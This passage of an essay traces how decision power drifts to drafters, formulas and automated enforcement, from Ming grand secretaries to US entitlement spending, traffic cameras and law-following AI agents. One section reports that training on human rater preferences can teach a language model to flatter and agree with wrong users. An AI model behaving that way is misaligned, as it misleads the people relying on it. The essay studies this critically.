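Later emperors relied on the Grand Secretariat, a group of up to six scholars who ranked well below the ministers. The secretaries read incoming memorials and attached a slip of paper to each with a suggested reply. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write something else, but he usually approved it. According to the dynasty's official history, which Niu quotes, the emperor accepted whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected.

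A first draft has this power because approving it takes much less work than replacing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a full check takes an hour, one draft in fifty is wrong, and fixing a wrong one takes twenty hours. A check then takes 60 minutes and saves an average of 24, so a sensible official signs without checking. A better drafter makes fewer errors, which makes checking even less worthwhile. A drafter with private aims can advance them considerably by keeping each departure from the official's wishes too small to justify an hour's check.

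Still, a high approval rate doesn't prove that the drafter is in charge. A good secretary learns what the emperor wants and writes that, so the emperor can approve every draft and still be in control. Research on American policy has the same difficulty when rich and average citizens agree, because either group could be the one with influence. Telling who is in control requires cases where the two sides want different things.

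Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful of the grand secretaries, ran the government for ten years from 1572, while the Wanli emperor was a boy. The eunuch who oversaw the red-ink approvals helped him, so by then even the approvals were no longer the emperor's own. After Zhang died in 1582, Wanli stripped him of his honours and seized his family's property. The emperor had his authority back, but he still could not govern without a powerful drafter. He did not take up the work himself, and he left memorials unanswered and senior posts empty for years at a time.

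A later dynasty, the Qing, found a partial remedy. From the 1690s the Kangxi emperor asked chosen officials to write to him privately, outside the regular channels, and he answered them in his own hand. He could then compare what the secretariat told him with what a provincial governor had seen. This worked, but it required someone to keep reading the letters. His successor greatly expanded the system, and eventually there were too many letters for the emperor to handle without help. By the 1730s a new body, the Grand Council, was drafting replies to them.

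### Niu's "Chancellor Trap"

Niu calls the general danger the "Chancellor Trap". Rulers keep the right to decide, while power gathers among those who sort the information, write the drafts and define good performance. This resembles the gap between formal authority and working control. Niu calls the formal right to decide *auctoritas* and the practical capacity *potestas*, the reverse of how Augustus used the words.

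In this account, the modern equivalent of the Tang queue is retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns a question and a store of documents into lists of numbers, measures which documents lie closest to the question, and passes only the top few to a language model, which writes its answer from them. A minister can look up the sources the answer cites but cannot see that a report was left out because it ranked eleventh in a search that kept ten. The equivalent of the Ming slip is a fluent draft written by the language model. Some parliaments already use AI to help draft laws.

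Niu's third parallel comes from the Qin dynasty in 207 BC. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this to training that rewards a language model when human raters like its answers, which can teach the model to agree with people who are wrong. Both discourage honesty, but the comparison is strained. Zhao Gao meant to frighten his colleagues and find out who would resist him, while raters who prefer agreeable answers have no such plan. Developers can also measure the resulting flattery and train against it.

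The Chinese intermediaries also had ambitions of their own, a danger that a search index doesn't pose. But if every ministry bought the same system, there would be a new danger, because they would all miss the same documents. An emperor who suspected a secretary could replace him with another, who would make different mistakes.

Niu's best-known modern example also shows that an opponent with a strong reason to check a persuasive draft can defeat it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu fairly blames the effort that checking takes. But the airline's lawyers did the checking that the other side had skipped, couldn't find the precedents and told the judge, who fined the lawyer who had relied on them. Emperors rarely allowed anyone to act as an opponent, and most decisions inside a ministry have no opponent either.

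Two of Niu's proposed remedies would help supply one. Systems that prepare important decisions would log the documents they found but left out, with a reason for each, so that an auditor could see whether they regularly dropped a certain kind of evidence. Every important draft would also come with a written case against it, and the official would have to record a choice between the two. These remedies would make errors easier to find, but they would also create more paperwork, and a busy official could approve the counter-case as carelessly as the draft. Both would therefore need auditors with time to read.

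### Safer states or quieter ones?

If intermediaries absorb bad news, governments that run more of their business through digital systems should have fewer public failures, whether or not they make fewer mistakes. Niu tests this on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a catalogue built from press stories and other public reports, recorded any AI incident in a country in a given year. The main predictor is the country's score the previous year on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how well countries provide public services online from 0 to 1. Using the previous year's score leaves 80 country-years. Niu compares each country with itself over time, allowing for a steady trend.

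The coefficient is -1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. Taken literally, a country whose score rises by 0.1 becomes about ten percentage points less likely to have any recorded incident the following year. With only ten countries, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about one. Niu reports the result as significant only at the 10 percent level and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe".

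Even that probably overstates how much we can learn from the data. The 80 observations are repeated measurements of ten countries, and standard errors calculated from so few groups tend to be too small. The UN publishes its index every two years, so about half of the annual scores must be repeated or interpolated from other years. In a second model, the relationship runs in the same direction, but that model includes only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others.

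A third model weakens the case further, because it shows practically no relationship between online services and the number of incidents per million people (coefficient -0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu interprets this to mean that digital administration affects whether any failures surface, but not how many there are once they do. But the model covers all 80 country-years, including those with no incidents, so if digital states really kept failures out of sight, their overall count should fall too.

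The measure also fits the theory poorly. Niu's theory concerns officials who deal with complaints before the public hears of them, but the database covers AI failures of every kind, many of them involving private companies. Better online government services, such as passport renewal, seem unlikely to affect whether newspapers report a self-driving car crash.

Suppose that all these problems went away and the result held up in fifty countries. It still could not distinguish a safer state from a quieter one. The chance of a recorded failure is roughly

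P(recorded) = P(failure) × P(public, given a failure)

and the database measures only the left-hand side. A country where failures happen 40 percent of the time and half of them become public has the same 20 percent record as one where failures happen 20 percent of the time and all of them do. The first is hiding half its failures and the second is hiding none. Niu accepts this, and points to Australia's unlawful Robodebt welfare debts and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as harms that built up in highly digital states while the public record stayed quiet. They prove that silence can be misleading. They can't show how often it is, since a quiet system that works well never becomes a scandal.

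To separate the two explanations, someone would have to count failures without waiting for complaints. An auditor could reopen a random sample of a ministry's decisions each year, count the wrong ones, and check how many of those had reached a court, a newspaper or a member of parliament.

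## The US federal budget and other spending that runs by formula

In Rome, Florence and China, somebody gained the control that officeholders lost, but in the US federal budget it is hard to say who did. Laws from past Congresses determine most of this year's federal spending and stay in force until a later Congress changes them. Most of their formulas are simple enough to work out on paper, and more than fifty years of records show how politicians and voters responded to them.

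### Spending without a yearly vote

Discretionary spending, which covers areas such as defence, courts and medical research, needs a new law every year. When Congress fails to pass one, government offices close, as many did in October 2025. Mandatory spending continues without a new law. Most of it goes to entitlements such as Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, Medicare, which provides health insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which provides it for people on low incomes. Congress sets the rules for who qualifies and what they get, but it doesn't vote on the total, because the government must pay everyone who qualifies.

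Congress doesn't vote on interest payments either, because a permanent law lets the Treasury make them. The amount depends on how much the government has borrowed and at what rates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, expects mandatory programmes and interest to make up 75 percent of federal spending in 2026 and 80 percent in 2036, according to the House Budget Committee (2026).

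Many entitlements also grow by indexation, which ties a payment to a published statistic. Social Security benefits rise each year by the rate of consumer price inflation, so a monthly pension of $2,000 becomes $2,060 after a year of 3 percent inflation. Before 1975, each increase required a special act of Congress, according to *Prior Cost-of-Living Adjustments*.

Indexation changes what happens to a payment when the legislature does nothing. Leaving a payment unindexed doesn't keep it under voters' control, because inflation then erodes its real value without a vote, as it has with the minimum wage.

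### Why legislators gave up the vote

When legislators index a programme so that spending rises automatically, they give up the credit they could win by voting for increases, such as bigger pensions in an election year. The American political scientist Kent Weaver studied why they accept this, when indexed programmes already made up more than a third of the federal budget. In *Automatic Government* (1988), he examined six areas, from food stamps to congressional pay, and concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. The reason, he had argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), is that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Congressional pay is the clearest case, since few legislators want to be seen voting themselves a raise.

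In September 1969, President Richard Nixon asked Congress to index Social Security, according to the Social Security Administration's *Legislative History*. Congress preferred to vote on the increases itself. Hodges recounts in *The cost of living it up* that three of these increases added up to more than 40 percent while prices rose by 27 percent. In 1972, an election year, Nixon was willing to sign another increase of 5 percent, and the Democrats in Congress were moving toward 10 percent.

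In 1972, Congress raised Social Security benefits by 20 percent. Senator Frank Church attached the increase, along with automatic cost-of-living adjustments (COLAs) from 1975, to a bill that raised the limit on federal debt. The Treasury was about to run out of authority to borrow, so the bill was hard to vote down. The Social Security Administration's *1972 COLA Amendments* records votes of 78 to 3 in the Senate and 302 to 35 in the House. Both parties thought they were being frugal, because automatic increases would remove the temptation to vote larger ones before elections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Faces Dilemma on Retiree Cost-of-Living Hike* (1985), Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee in charge of Social Security, remembered warning his colleagues that they were giving up "a good political plum".

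Blame avoidance explains only part of this. Congress took credit for the 20 percent increase, which reached pensioners a month before the election, and many supporters of indexation wanted to stop legislators from outbidding each other on benefits. The protection from blame mattered more later in the decade, when inflation rose sharply. The formula counted inflation twice for many new pensioners, and over ten years benefits rose by 108 percent while prices rose by 78 percent. Legislators did not have to vote for any of those increases, but they did have to vote to correct the formula in 1977 and to raise payroll taxes that year and again in 1983. The formula also achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Almost 20 percent of Americans over 65 were poor in 1972, about double the rate for everyone else. By 1983 the rate had fallen to 14.5 percent, slightly below that of everyone else.

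### The fiscal democracy index

Eugene Steuerle, an economist and former Treasury official, thinks that laws like this have taken too many choices away from today's voters. Steuerle, in *Our Fiscal Situation Threatens Democracy, Not Just The Economy*, describes the fiscal democracy index, which he developed with Tim Roeper. It is the share of federal revenue left after mandatory programmes and interest:

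F = 100 × (R − M − I) / R

where R is revenue, M is mandatory spending and I is net interest. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) gives revenue of $5,235 billion and mandatory spending of $4,168 billion. Net interest was $970 billion, according to CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits. So

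F = 100 × (5,235 − 4,168 − 970) / 5,235 ≈ 1.9

That left $97 billion, about a ninth of what the armed forces cost that year. The result depends a little on which interest figure is used. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) has a larger one, $1,028 billion, because it counts only interest on the public debt and leaves out other interest that the government pays and receives. With that figure, the index would be 0.7 percent.

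The index was above 60 percent through most of the 1960s and moved between 20 and 40 percent from the mid-1970s to 2000. It was about zero by 2025 and went negative in fiscal 2026. *Policy Optionality Index*, in which the writer Dror Poleg publishes the same measure under another name, finds that mandatory programmes and interest took more than all federal revenue that year.

CBO has not yet published the final breakdown for 2026, but we can estimate the index because revenue minus mandatory spending and interest equals discretionary spending minus the deficit. CBO's projections imply discretionary spending of about $1.9 trillion. The deficit was $1.99 trillion (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion*, 2026), and revenue was $5.4 trillion (Ma, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, 2026). Dividing the difference by revenue gives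 an index of roughly minus 2 percent. Tariff refunds account for part of the fall, so a single year's figure deserves limited weight. CBO's projections for 2036 give about minus 10 percent, which shows the trend more clearly.

### Does this limit voters?

Steuerle's argument is mainly about growth. After the Second World War, the federal debt was about as large relative to the economy as it is now, but very little spending was mandatory, so each Congress could decide how to use the new revenue that growth brought in. Today existing law commits that revenue in advance. CBO's projections support this. Between 2025 and 2036, annual revenue grows by about $3.1 trillion, while mandatory spending and interest grow by about $4.0 trillion, or about $1.30 for each extra dollar of revenue.

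He also thinks the constitution's checks and balances now have the opposite effect on spending. The House, the Senate and the president once had to agree before it could grow, but now it keeps growing unless they agree to stop it. Anyone who wants something new must first break a promise about benefits or taxes.

Congress still has choices when the index is zero. In 2025 it spent about $1.9 trillion on discretionary programmes and in effect borrowed nearly all of it. If it had collected a tenth more in taxes that year, the index would have been 11 percent. The index falls when Congress cuts taxes as well as when benefits grow, and it is odd to call a tax cut that voters asked for a loss of democracy. The index also doesn't account for where revenue comes from, so a state funded by something other than its citizens' taxes could have a high index and still depend little on its citizens.

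An obvious objection to Steuerle is that these programmes persist because voters want them. In 1985 Senate Republicans tried to skip one cost-of-living increase, which would have saved $6.8 billion. Their plan passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but President Reagan abandoned it that summer, and the Republicans lost the Senate the next year. In 1986 inflation looked likely to fall below the 3 percent threshold for an increase. Heritage Foundation's *The Social Security "COLA"* (1986) urged Congress to keep the threshold, but Congress abolished it and pensioners got a 1.3 percent increase. A law that took effect in January 2025 raised benefits for some retired public employees and others, with $17 billion in back payments.

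It is hard to conclude from this record that voters are stuck with Social Security against their will. Congress would almost certainly renew the programme if it needed a new vote every year.

But politicians may overestimate how strongly voters will defend other benefits. Wenzelburger (2014) points to research that finds no systematic punishment at the polls for governments that cut welfare, and argues that politicians respond to the risk they perceive. If so, a programme can survive partly because politicians are afraid to test whether voters would mind losing it. Automatic renewal makes this more likely because it lets politicians keep the programme without raising the question.

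The events of 2025 offer a more direct test. If the 2024 election had gone the other way, customs duties probably would not have jumped from $77 billion to $195 billion in a year, and Congress probably would not have passed the summer 2025 budget law, which cut taxes and reduced planned Medicaid spending. The law's changes to student loans reduced recorded spending by $131 billion in one month, although that figure combines many years of future payments. The tariff increase equaled about 2 percent of that year's revenue, and the student loan change equaled about 2 percent of spending. Both are modest, but the law's effects on Medicaid build up over a decade.

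Republicans passed it without a single Democratic vote in either house. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate change taxes and most mandatory programmes, though not Social Security, by simple majority. Congress still has both formal authority over mandatory spending and working control of it, because the payments change when Congress changes the rules. So the federal budget is not hollow. Steuerle is right that existing commitments make new programmes more expensive to start. The people who lose from this are hard to organise because, unlike pensioners whose cheques shrink, they don't notice the loss of something they never had, such as a nursery that Congress might have funded with more money.

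### Formulas that politicians overrode

Congress had little trouble stopping two formulas that were supposed to restrain Medicare. This suggests that automatic spending has not slipped out of politicians' control, because if it had, they would struggle to stop a formula that hurt their voters.

In 1997 Congress tied doctors' fees to a target for total Medicare spending on their services, and let the target grow roughly in line with the economy. When spending went over the target, a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate cut fees to recover the difference. It cut them by about 5 percent in 2002. Doctors warned that they would stop seeing Medicare patients, and early in 2003 Congress cancelled the next cut.

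When Congress cancelled a cut, the overspending stayed in the formula's running total. Suppose the target is 100 a year and doctors' bills come to 105. If Congress blocks the cut, the next year begins with 5 still to recover, and any new overspending is added to that. The scheduled cuts therefore became larger and harder to accept. A 21 percent cut took legal effect in June 2010, and Congress reversed it within the month. Congress passed seventeen temporary fixes before it repealed the formula in April 2015, thirteen years after the first cut. The formula still had some influence on fees, because negotiations started from a large cut. Doctors usually counted a small increase or a freeze as a victory, and their fees fell behind inflation.

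The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to propose savings whenever Medicare spending per person was growing too fast. Its proposals would take effect unless Congress found equivalent savings or rejected them by a large majority. Congress also tried to protect the board from future Congresses by allowing a special resolution to abolish it only during a short period in 2017, and only if three-fifths of each house agreed. But Medicare spending grew too slowly to trigger the mechanism, and the board never proposed a cut. Doctors, hospitals and members of both parties disliked the board, and no president appointed anyone to it. In February 2018, Congress abolished it in an ordinary budget law, which the House passed with 240 votes, fewer than the 261 that the special resolution would have needed.

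Sweden came much closer to letting its formula run. Its 1990s pension reform fixed the contribution rate permanently and left benefits to adjust. If the system's assets fall below what it owes, pensions grow more slowly or shrink until the two balance. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, calls the reform a masterpiece of blame avoidance. Its supporters renamed the mechanism from the "brake" to "automatic balancing", which sounded less like a cut.

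The financial crisis triggered the brake. The system's reserve funds lost 194 billion kronor in 2008, more than 21 percent of their value, and officials expected this to reduce pensions by 3.28 percent in 2010, with an election due that September. A former finance minister proposed putting 200 billion kronor of general tax revenue into the system. The five parties behind the original reform agreed on a smaller change, using the reserve funds' average value over three years in the formula, which spread out the cut but added no money. The change became law in 2009, about a year after the crash. Pensions still fell by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011, although the government partly offset the cuts by lowering pensioners' income tax.

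Weaver sees this as a sign of resilience, which he attributes to the agreement among the five parties. It also shows that voters can overlook a formula for years and then suddenly notice it. In a television advertisement for the 2010 election, the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats asked viewers to choose between an "immigration brake" and a "pension brake". Germany had no comparable agreement by then, and its parliament was less willing to leave the pension formula alone. In May 2008, with an election the following year, it suspended part of the formula so that pensions would rise by 1.1 percent rather than 0.46.

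Politicians can also influence a formula's result without changing the law. Canada's 1997 pension reform made future tax increases and benefit freezes depend on a forecast by the government's chief actuary. Shortly before the first forecast was due, the government fired him. He said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after an early estimate pointed to a small tax increase, but the government denied that this was why it fired him. His replacement's forecast showed a small surplus, so the formula triggered no tax increase or benefit freeze.

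Some automatic cuts survive, such as the 2 percent cut to most Medicare payments, which began in 2013 and has continued except for a suspension during the pandemic. That cut is small and hard for patients to notice. Large cuts that people can see coming have survived much less often, while Social Security's automatic increases have continued for half a century. Democratic feedback seems to work well for organised groups that face a loss on a known date.

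### A formula and a learned model

All these overrides depended on people being able to read the rule. Hardly any voters have to read a formula themselves, as long as somebody outside the ministry can. Medicare's actuaries could calculate next year's cut to doctors' fees months in advance, and the doctors' lobby could take the number to Congress. Actuaries could also find the double counting in the 1972 Social Security formula and identify the part of the law that needed fixing. Few Swedish pensioners understood how balancing worked, but experts could explain it to the newspapers and the parties.

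Unlike a written formula, a learned model is produced by software that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's outputs match examples, such as past decisions about who needed how much care. A government could use the model to set each person's payment. There might be no clause explaining why one claimant gets $900 and another $740, and updating the model could change both amounts without anyone having decided to change them. Publishing the internal numbers wouldn't help much, because neither a legislator nor an expert could work out a policy from them. Outsiders could still test the model by changing one fact at a time in an invented application and checking how the payment changes. That would reveal a good deal, but only about the cases they tried, and only if the government gave them access.

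A parliament could also quickly repeal the law behind such a model. Deciding what to pay people the next month would be harder. When Congress repealed the formula for doctors' fees, it put a short list of annual percentages into the new law, and the existing system could apply them at once. If a model had set millions of individual payments for ten years, and the officials who used to assess claims had left, there might be no rule to go back to. Legislators could then be unable in practice to stop using the model, despite having full legal authority over it.

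A law that authorises a learned model could avoid some of this by also including a crude written formula, such as last year's payment plus inflation, and requiring the ministry to show every year that it can still pay people that way. Payments under the formula would match people's needs less well, but parliament could use it instead if it wanted to switch the model off.

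## Traffic cameras and the idea of perfect enforcement

Traffic cameras are among the most familiar automated decision systems, and they enforce rules with almost no involvement from officials. A sensor measures a car's speed or detects that it has run a red light, software reads the number plate, and a computer prints a fine for the owner. Like the Medicare formulas, a speed limit is a rule that anyone can read, and drivers in France and Texas who hated the cameras got their governments to change policy. Some legal scholars worry about what would happen if enforcement became so thorough that nobody could break the rule.

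### France: the limit changed and the cameras stayed

France began installing automatic speed cameras in 2003. Blais and Carnis (2015) compared casualties before and after the programme began and linked it to a 19.7 percent fall in road deaths. Annual deaths fell from 7,242 in 2002 to 3,267 in 2022, according to the interior ministry's answer to Lelouis's parliamentary question *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (2023). Safer cars must account for some of that fall.

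In January 2018 the French government announced that on 1 July it would lower the speed limit on two-way country roads without a central barrier from 90 to 80 km/h. People began damaging cameras that same month, according to a ministry answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The damage became far worse after the yellow-vest protests over fuel taxes began on 17 November. In January 2019 a ministry spokesman told CNN (2019) that protesters had damaged 60 percent of the country's fixed cameras. Some needed only cleaning or repair, but vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras between November and March, according to the ministry's later reply to Gouttefarde's *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (2018). The state had expected €928 million from the cameras in 2018 but collected €209 million less, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera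 damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’*.

Mediapart reported that the road safety department blamed the broken cameras for a 17 percent rise in road deaths, to 253, in February 2019. Monthly totals can vary by twenty or so by chance, so one month's rise is weak evidence that the broken cameras were to blame. The evidence for the lower speed limit is stronger. The official evaluation, Cerema's *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), found 331 fewer deaths on the affected network over 18 months than in the reference period, a 12 percent fall compared with other roads. The lower limit added about 50 seconds to a 50-kilometre trip, although drivers believed they were losing more than two minutes. Support for the limit rose from 30 percent in April 2018 to 48 percent in June 2020.

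By then the government had given way, with a law of December 2019 that let each of France's departments restore 90 km/h on its own roads after a safety study. Ledoux, Malagutti and Salathé (2024), in *Relèvement de la Vitesse Maximale Autorisée à 90 km/h sur certaines RD*, found that 45 departments had done so by the end of 2022, on 14 percent of all departmental roads. They estimate that those departments had 83 more deaths than they otherwise would have. The estimate is tentative, because deaths did not clearly rise more where councils had raised the limit on more of their roads.

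By February 2026, 52 departments had abandoned the 80 km/h limit, according to The Connexion's *52nd French department abandons 80km/h speed limit*. The Connexion's *Two Normandy departments set to reduce 90 km/h speed limits* (2026) reports that a road safety group then won a case in Caen against the higher limits in Orne and Calvados, and that almost 2,500 kilometres of road had to go back to 80 km/h that June. Councils, courts and campaigners on both sides could still change the rule.

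The state kept the cameras throughout and replaced the wrecked ones with turret models that are harder to reach. It is hard to say how much the vandalism contributed to the change in the speed limit, since many rural politicians had opposed the 80 km/h limit through ordinary politics from the start.

### Houston: voters against red-light cameras

Houston began using red-light cameras in 2006. In November 2010 its voters rejected them by 52.8 to 47.2 percent after a campaign led by three brothers, according to The Box Houston's *Houston voters put the brakes on the city’s 70 red-light cameras*. The cameras had brought in more than $44 million, and the brothers called them a money grab. A federal judge struck down the vote in 2011, and the city switched the cameras back on (Insurance Journal, 2011). But the city council ended the programme that August. Voters in Tucson, Arizona, got rid of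 their traffic cameras in 2015, and Texas banned red-light cameras statewide in 2019.

Whether Houston lost a useful safety measure is disputed. Insurance Journal cites a Texas study that found 28 percent fewer crashes at 31 Houston intersections after two years of cameras. *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, by Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, found that crashes fell by almost 30 percent at intersections with one camera. But cities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad run of crashes, and such runs often end by themselves, so crashes might have fallen without the cameras.

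The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher avoided much of this problem by studying what happened when the vote ended the programme. Gallagher reported in Scientific American that side-on crashes rose by 26 percent, while all other kinds fell by 18 percent, presumably because fewer drivers braked hard at the lights. About a third of crashes at Houston's intersections are side-on, so for every 100 crashes beforehand, side-on crashes rose from about 33 to 42 and the rest fell from 67 to 55, for a total of 97. That change is too small to distinguish from zero, and the economists found no clear effect on injuries either.

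Cameras have a better record on deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that they had cut the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes by 24 percent in 14 large cities. The institute's survey *Most drivers favor red light cameras* (2011) found that most Houston drivers still favoured the cameras after the city had voted against them. Voters and drivers are different groups, and people who have paid a fine have more reason to turn out.

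### Custers: lawbreaking as a signal

Perfect enforcement means detecting and punishing every breach of a rule, or making breaches impossible. Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that perfect enforcement would keep legal systems from adapting. Ideas of fairness change, and people who break a rule sometimes show that it is out of date. Police can decide not to pursue them, judges can interpret the rule more narrowly, and legislators can repeal it. If nobody ever breaks the rule, officials may not notice that it has become unfair.

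Custers compares this to evolution, in which natural selection can only work on a species whose members vary. He accepts that most lawbreaking, like most mutations, does no good. He wants police and judges to remain free to leave a breach unpunished, as long as they explain why, but he doesn't want a legal right to break the law, which he calls a contradiction.

Custers distinguishes two ways of enforcing law with technology. Surveillance detects a breach so that officials can punish it. Technoregulation makes breaking a rule physically or technically impossible by design, as with software that stops drones from flying near airports. He mostly treats speed cameras as surveillance but once calls them technoregulation. Surveillance is the better description, because a driver can still speed and then contest the fine in court. In his example, a judge cancels the fine of a man whose wife had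 gone into labour in the passenger seat.

Surveillance that punishes people produces fines, angry drivers and court cases, which can all start democratic feedback. Cameras that only record number plates, like those of the Estonian police, give drivers much less to contest. Technoregulation produces no fines or defendants, and Custers adds that people often can't tell who set the rule, especially online, where private companies decide what their filters block.

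### Do the usual examples support him?

Opponents of racial segregation in the United States used civil disobedience, which means deliberately breaking a law, usually in public, to get a law changed. In 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, aged fifteen, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She became one of four plaintiffs in the lawsuit that ended segregation on the city's buses the next year. Enforcing the law helped the campaign against it, since arrests gave the movement plaintiffs and publicity. A machine that made it impossible to break the seating rules would have prevented the arrests, but black residents could still have boycotted the buses, as they did for more than a year.

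South Africa's pass laws, which restricted where black people could live and work, fit Custers's argument more closely. Police made millions of arrests, but people kept moving to the cities, and the government repealed the laws in 1986. However, employers there also needed workers, so implicit feedback contributed to the repeal. If the state had been able to block every unauthorised journey, it might have kept the laws longer.

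Custers also uses the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. These show laws falling out of use, not people forcing a change by breaking them. Denmark's case even suggests that enforcing a law can prompt its repeal. Its blasphemy law survived for decades with hardly any prosecutions. In February 2017 prosecutors charged a man who had burned a Quran, and parliament repealed the law within four months. In 2023 it passed a narrower ban on mistreating holy books. Custers also cites a statewide ban on traffic cameras in Iowa, but that ban never became law, and the newspaper story he cites reports only a vote in the state senate.

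The French speed limit shows how hard lawbreaking can be to interpret. The affected roads became safer and the limit grew more popular, but Cerema found that 58 percent of car drivers on those roads still drove faster than 80 km/h in December 2019. A legislator who looked only at that figure might conclude that the public had rejected the limit. People break even good rules when doing so is convenient, so a count of breaches can suggest which rules to review but can't show that a rule is unfair.

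### Grant's reply: enforce bad laws strictly

The opposite view is that strict enforcement is the quickest way to get rid of a bad law. People often credit it to Abraham Lincoln, but Popik, in *The best way to get a bad law repealed*, finds no evidence that he said it. Ulysses S. Grant said something similar in his first inaugural address in 1869, reprinted by Salem Press. He promised to execute every law, including those he disliked, and said he knew no method of securing the repeal of bad laws "so effective as their stringent execution".

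In Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, the lawyer Steven Foster uses traffic cameras to illustrate the argument that lax enforcement lets legislators keep rules they would never dare apply to everyone. American drivers routinely go a few miles an hour over the limit. If cameras on every corner fined them for going even one mile an hour over, they would complain until their representatives raised the limit. Foster still opposes perfect enforcement, because he thinks that people under constant watch lose the habit of judging for themselves and that a tyrant could take over the system.

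Grant's argument assumes that the people who suffer under a law can vote out the people who made it. Southern states enforced segregation strictly for more than half a century, but this did nothing to bring about repeal, because they kept most of their black citizens from voting. Prohibition, by contrast, annoyed millions of voters. Congress raised the penalties for selling alcohol in 1929, and Prohibition was repealed by the end of 1933. That repeal could also support Custers's argument, because people had been drinking illegally all along, and the government badly wanted alcohol taxes during the Depression.

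### A million drivers

A simple example shows how much depends on the method of enforcement. Imagine a country with one million drivers who each speed ten times a year, which makes ten million breaches. A fine is €100, and drivers take one fine in a hundred to court. (These numbers are invented.)

| Enforcement | Fines a year | Court cases a year | Likely protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach in a thousand fined | 10,000 | 100 | Little, since about one driver in a hundred gets a fine |
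| Every breach fined, nobody slows down | 10 million | 100,000 | Enormous, since each driver pays €1,000 |
| Every breach fined, nine in ten breaches stop | 1 million | 10,000 | Large, since the average driver still gets one fine |
| A limiter in every car | None | None | Mostly before the limiters arrive |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because people who knew they would be fined would slow down. But they would have to give up 99.9 percent of their speeding to bring the number of fines back to 10,000. For years, then, perfect surveillance would probably produce more fines, more court cases and more anger than the lax system it replaced. Grant's argument depends on this happening. A government that expected the anger might raise the speed limit in advance, or tell the police to ignore small breaches.

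With limiters, the same ten million decisions to speed would not appear in any court or police file. The man whose wife was in labour would not be fined, because his car would not let him speed. Drivers would object before the law passed and for as long afterwards as they remembered driving without limiters. Later complaints would mostly concern faults, such as a limiter that misread a sign and held a car at 30 km/h on a motorway. A government could fix every fault without ever having to defend the limit itself.

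Parliament could still raise the speed limit, and a driver could still write to a newspaper. Speed limiters would leave such explicit feedback legal but remove many of the events that prompt it. How much this matters depends on the rule. For example, few people would mind losing the chance to contest a device that stops drunk drivers from starting their cars.

### Rules for one person

Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, similarly distinguishes a speed bump from a speed limiter. A driver has to react to a speed bump and can still race over it, damaging the car, whereas a limiter acts in the driver's place. Günther, a law professor in Frankfurt, fears that people who never have to decide whether to obey will lose practice in moral judgment, including judgment about whether the laws are any good. That is plausible if people's lives are full of such devices,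 but much less so for one device in a car. He accepts that this is a matter of degree and has little objection to limiters or drink-driving locks on their own.

Günther's other worry weakens Grant's argument more. He discusses "micro-directives", a term from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for instructions that software works out for one person at one moment. A driver with twelve years' experience might have a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. The driver in the next lane would have a different limit, and neither would know the other's. Günther expects solidarity among citizens to break down, because nobody could imagine being in anyone else's position. Drivers who each had their own changing limit would find it much harder to agree on what they wanted repealed than the yellow vests, who could all name the 80 km/h limit.

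Strict enforcement could also stop a protest before it started. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that people who challenge a law could be punished by AI agents before a court has heard them. This could happen under surveillance if the system detected the organisers' small offences, such as an unpaid fee or a missing permit for a meeting. The risk is greatest when the government can choose whose offences to pursue.

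### AI that always obeys the law

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, raise the same issue. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025, where more than forty scholars discussed agents designed to refuse illegal orders. If people did most of their work through such agents, much lawbreaking would become impossible without anyone installing a limiter.

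The proceedings compare this to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support. Perfect enforcement could also make rarely enforced rules much harsher than legislators intended. The report gives the example of data protection, where regulators now pursue only some breaches. It concludes that, for many laws, agents probably should not obey perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a related paper that Kolt co-wrote, warns that AI which never contests settled readings of the law would cause its own problems. Lawyers often get a law reinterpreted by advising a client to act on a new reading and defend it in court. An agent that always took the safest reading would give courts fewer such cases.

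There is, however, a good case for making the government's own software stricter about the law than the software citizens use. Fear of prison or disgrace helps keep human officials within the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that software has no such fear. A state also loses implicit feedback when it no longer needs officials who can refuse orders, and agents that refused unlawful orders would replace some of it. They would protect citizens only from unlawful orders, though, and a state can hollow out while obeying every law.

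### When each prediction should hold

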